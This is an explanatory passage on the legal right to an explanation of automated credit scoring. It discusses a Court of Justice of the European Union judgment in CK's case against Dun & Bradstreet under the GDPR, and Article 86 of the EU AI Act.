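The Court of Justice of the European Union decided that someone in CK's position can demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She has to be able to understand the explanation, so a complex formula or a description of every step isn't enough. A company can't refuse to explain a system because it is complex. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the real assessment differed from the one Dun & Bradstreet had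 described to her, the company also had to explain how it reached the real result.

This is a demand for a short explanation at the level of the design stance. The bank could meet much of it without attributing any beliefs to the network, by telling the woman which data it used and that her score would have been 0.16 without the missed repayments. The judgment mentions a person's need to understand the "reasons" that led to a decision, but "reasons" here can mean what the decision was based on. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, says she must be able to understand both which data the company used and how it used them.

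The word "actually" means that a bank can't satisfy the GDPR with good reasons that had nothing to do with the score. A general statement of its goals wouldn't be enough either, although it might help the woman understand the rest. The judges said that the main purpose of the right is to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it, and people need to know the real basis of the decision to do that.

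The judgment also allows different audiences to see different amounts of information. If a company thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the applicant may see. An expert in CK's case had recommended giving her the formula and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so she could check the explanation. An authority could make such checks for an applicant who would have no use for the formula herself.

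But this right covers decisions based *solely* on automated processing. If an officer really considers the network's score along with the rest of the file and decides for herself, the GDPR right may not apply. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act can cover this case. It applies to decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems, including most systems that assess people's creditworthiness, if the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The affected person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

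Article 86 was originally set to apply from August 2, 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had delayed the Act's duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter from most of those duties, so the delay may not cover it. But people may find it hard to use a right about high-risk systems before the rules on those systems apply.

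Article 86 combines two levels of explanation. To explain the system's role, the bank would have to say what the score measured and how much it affected the officer's decision, which it can do from the design stance. The main elements of the decision could also include the officer's own reasons, and explaining those means describing what she believed rather than what the network did. If she thought the woman's new job was a good sign but refused the loan because the score was 0.31, the bank should say so.
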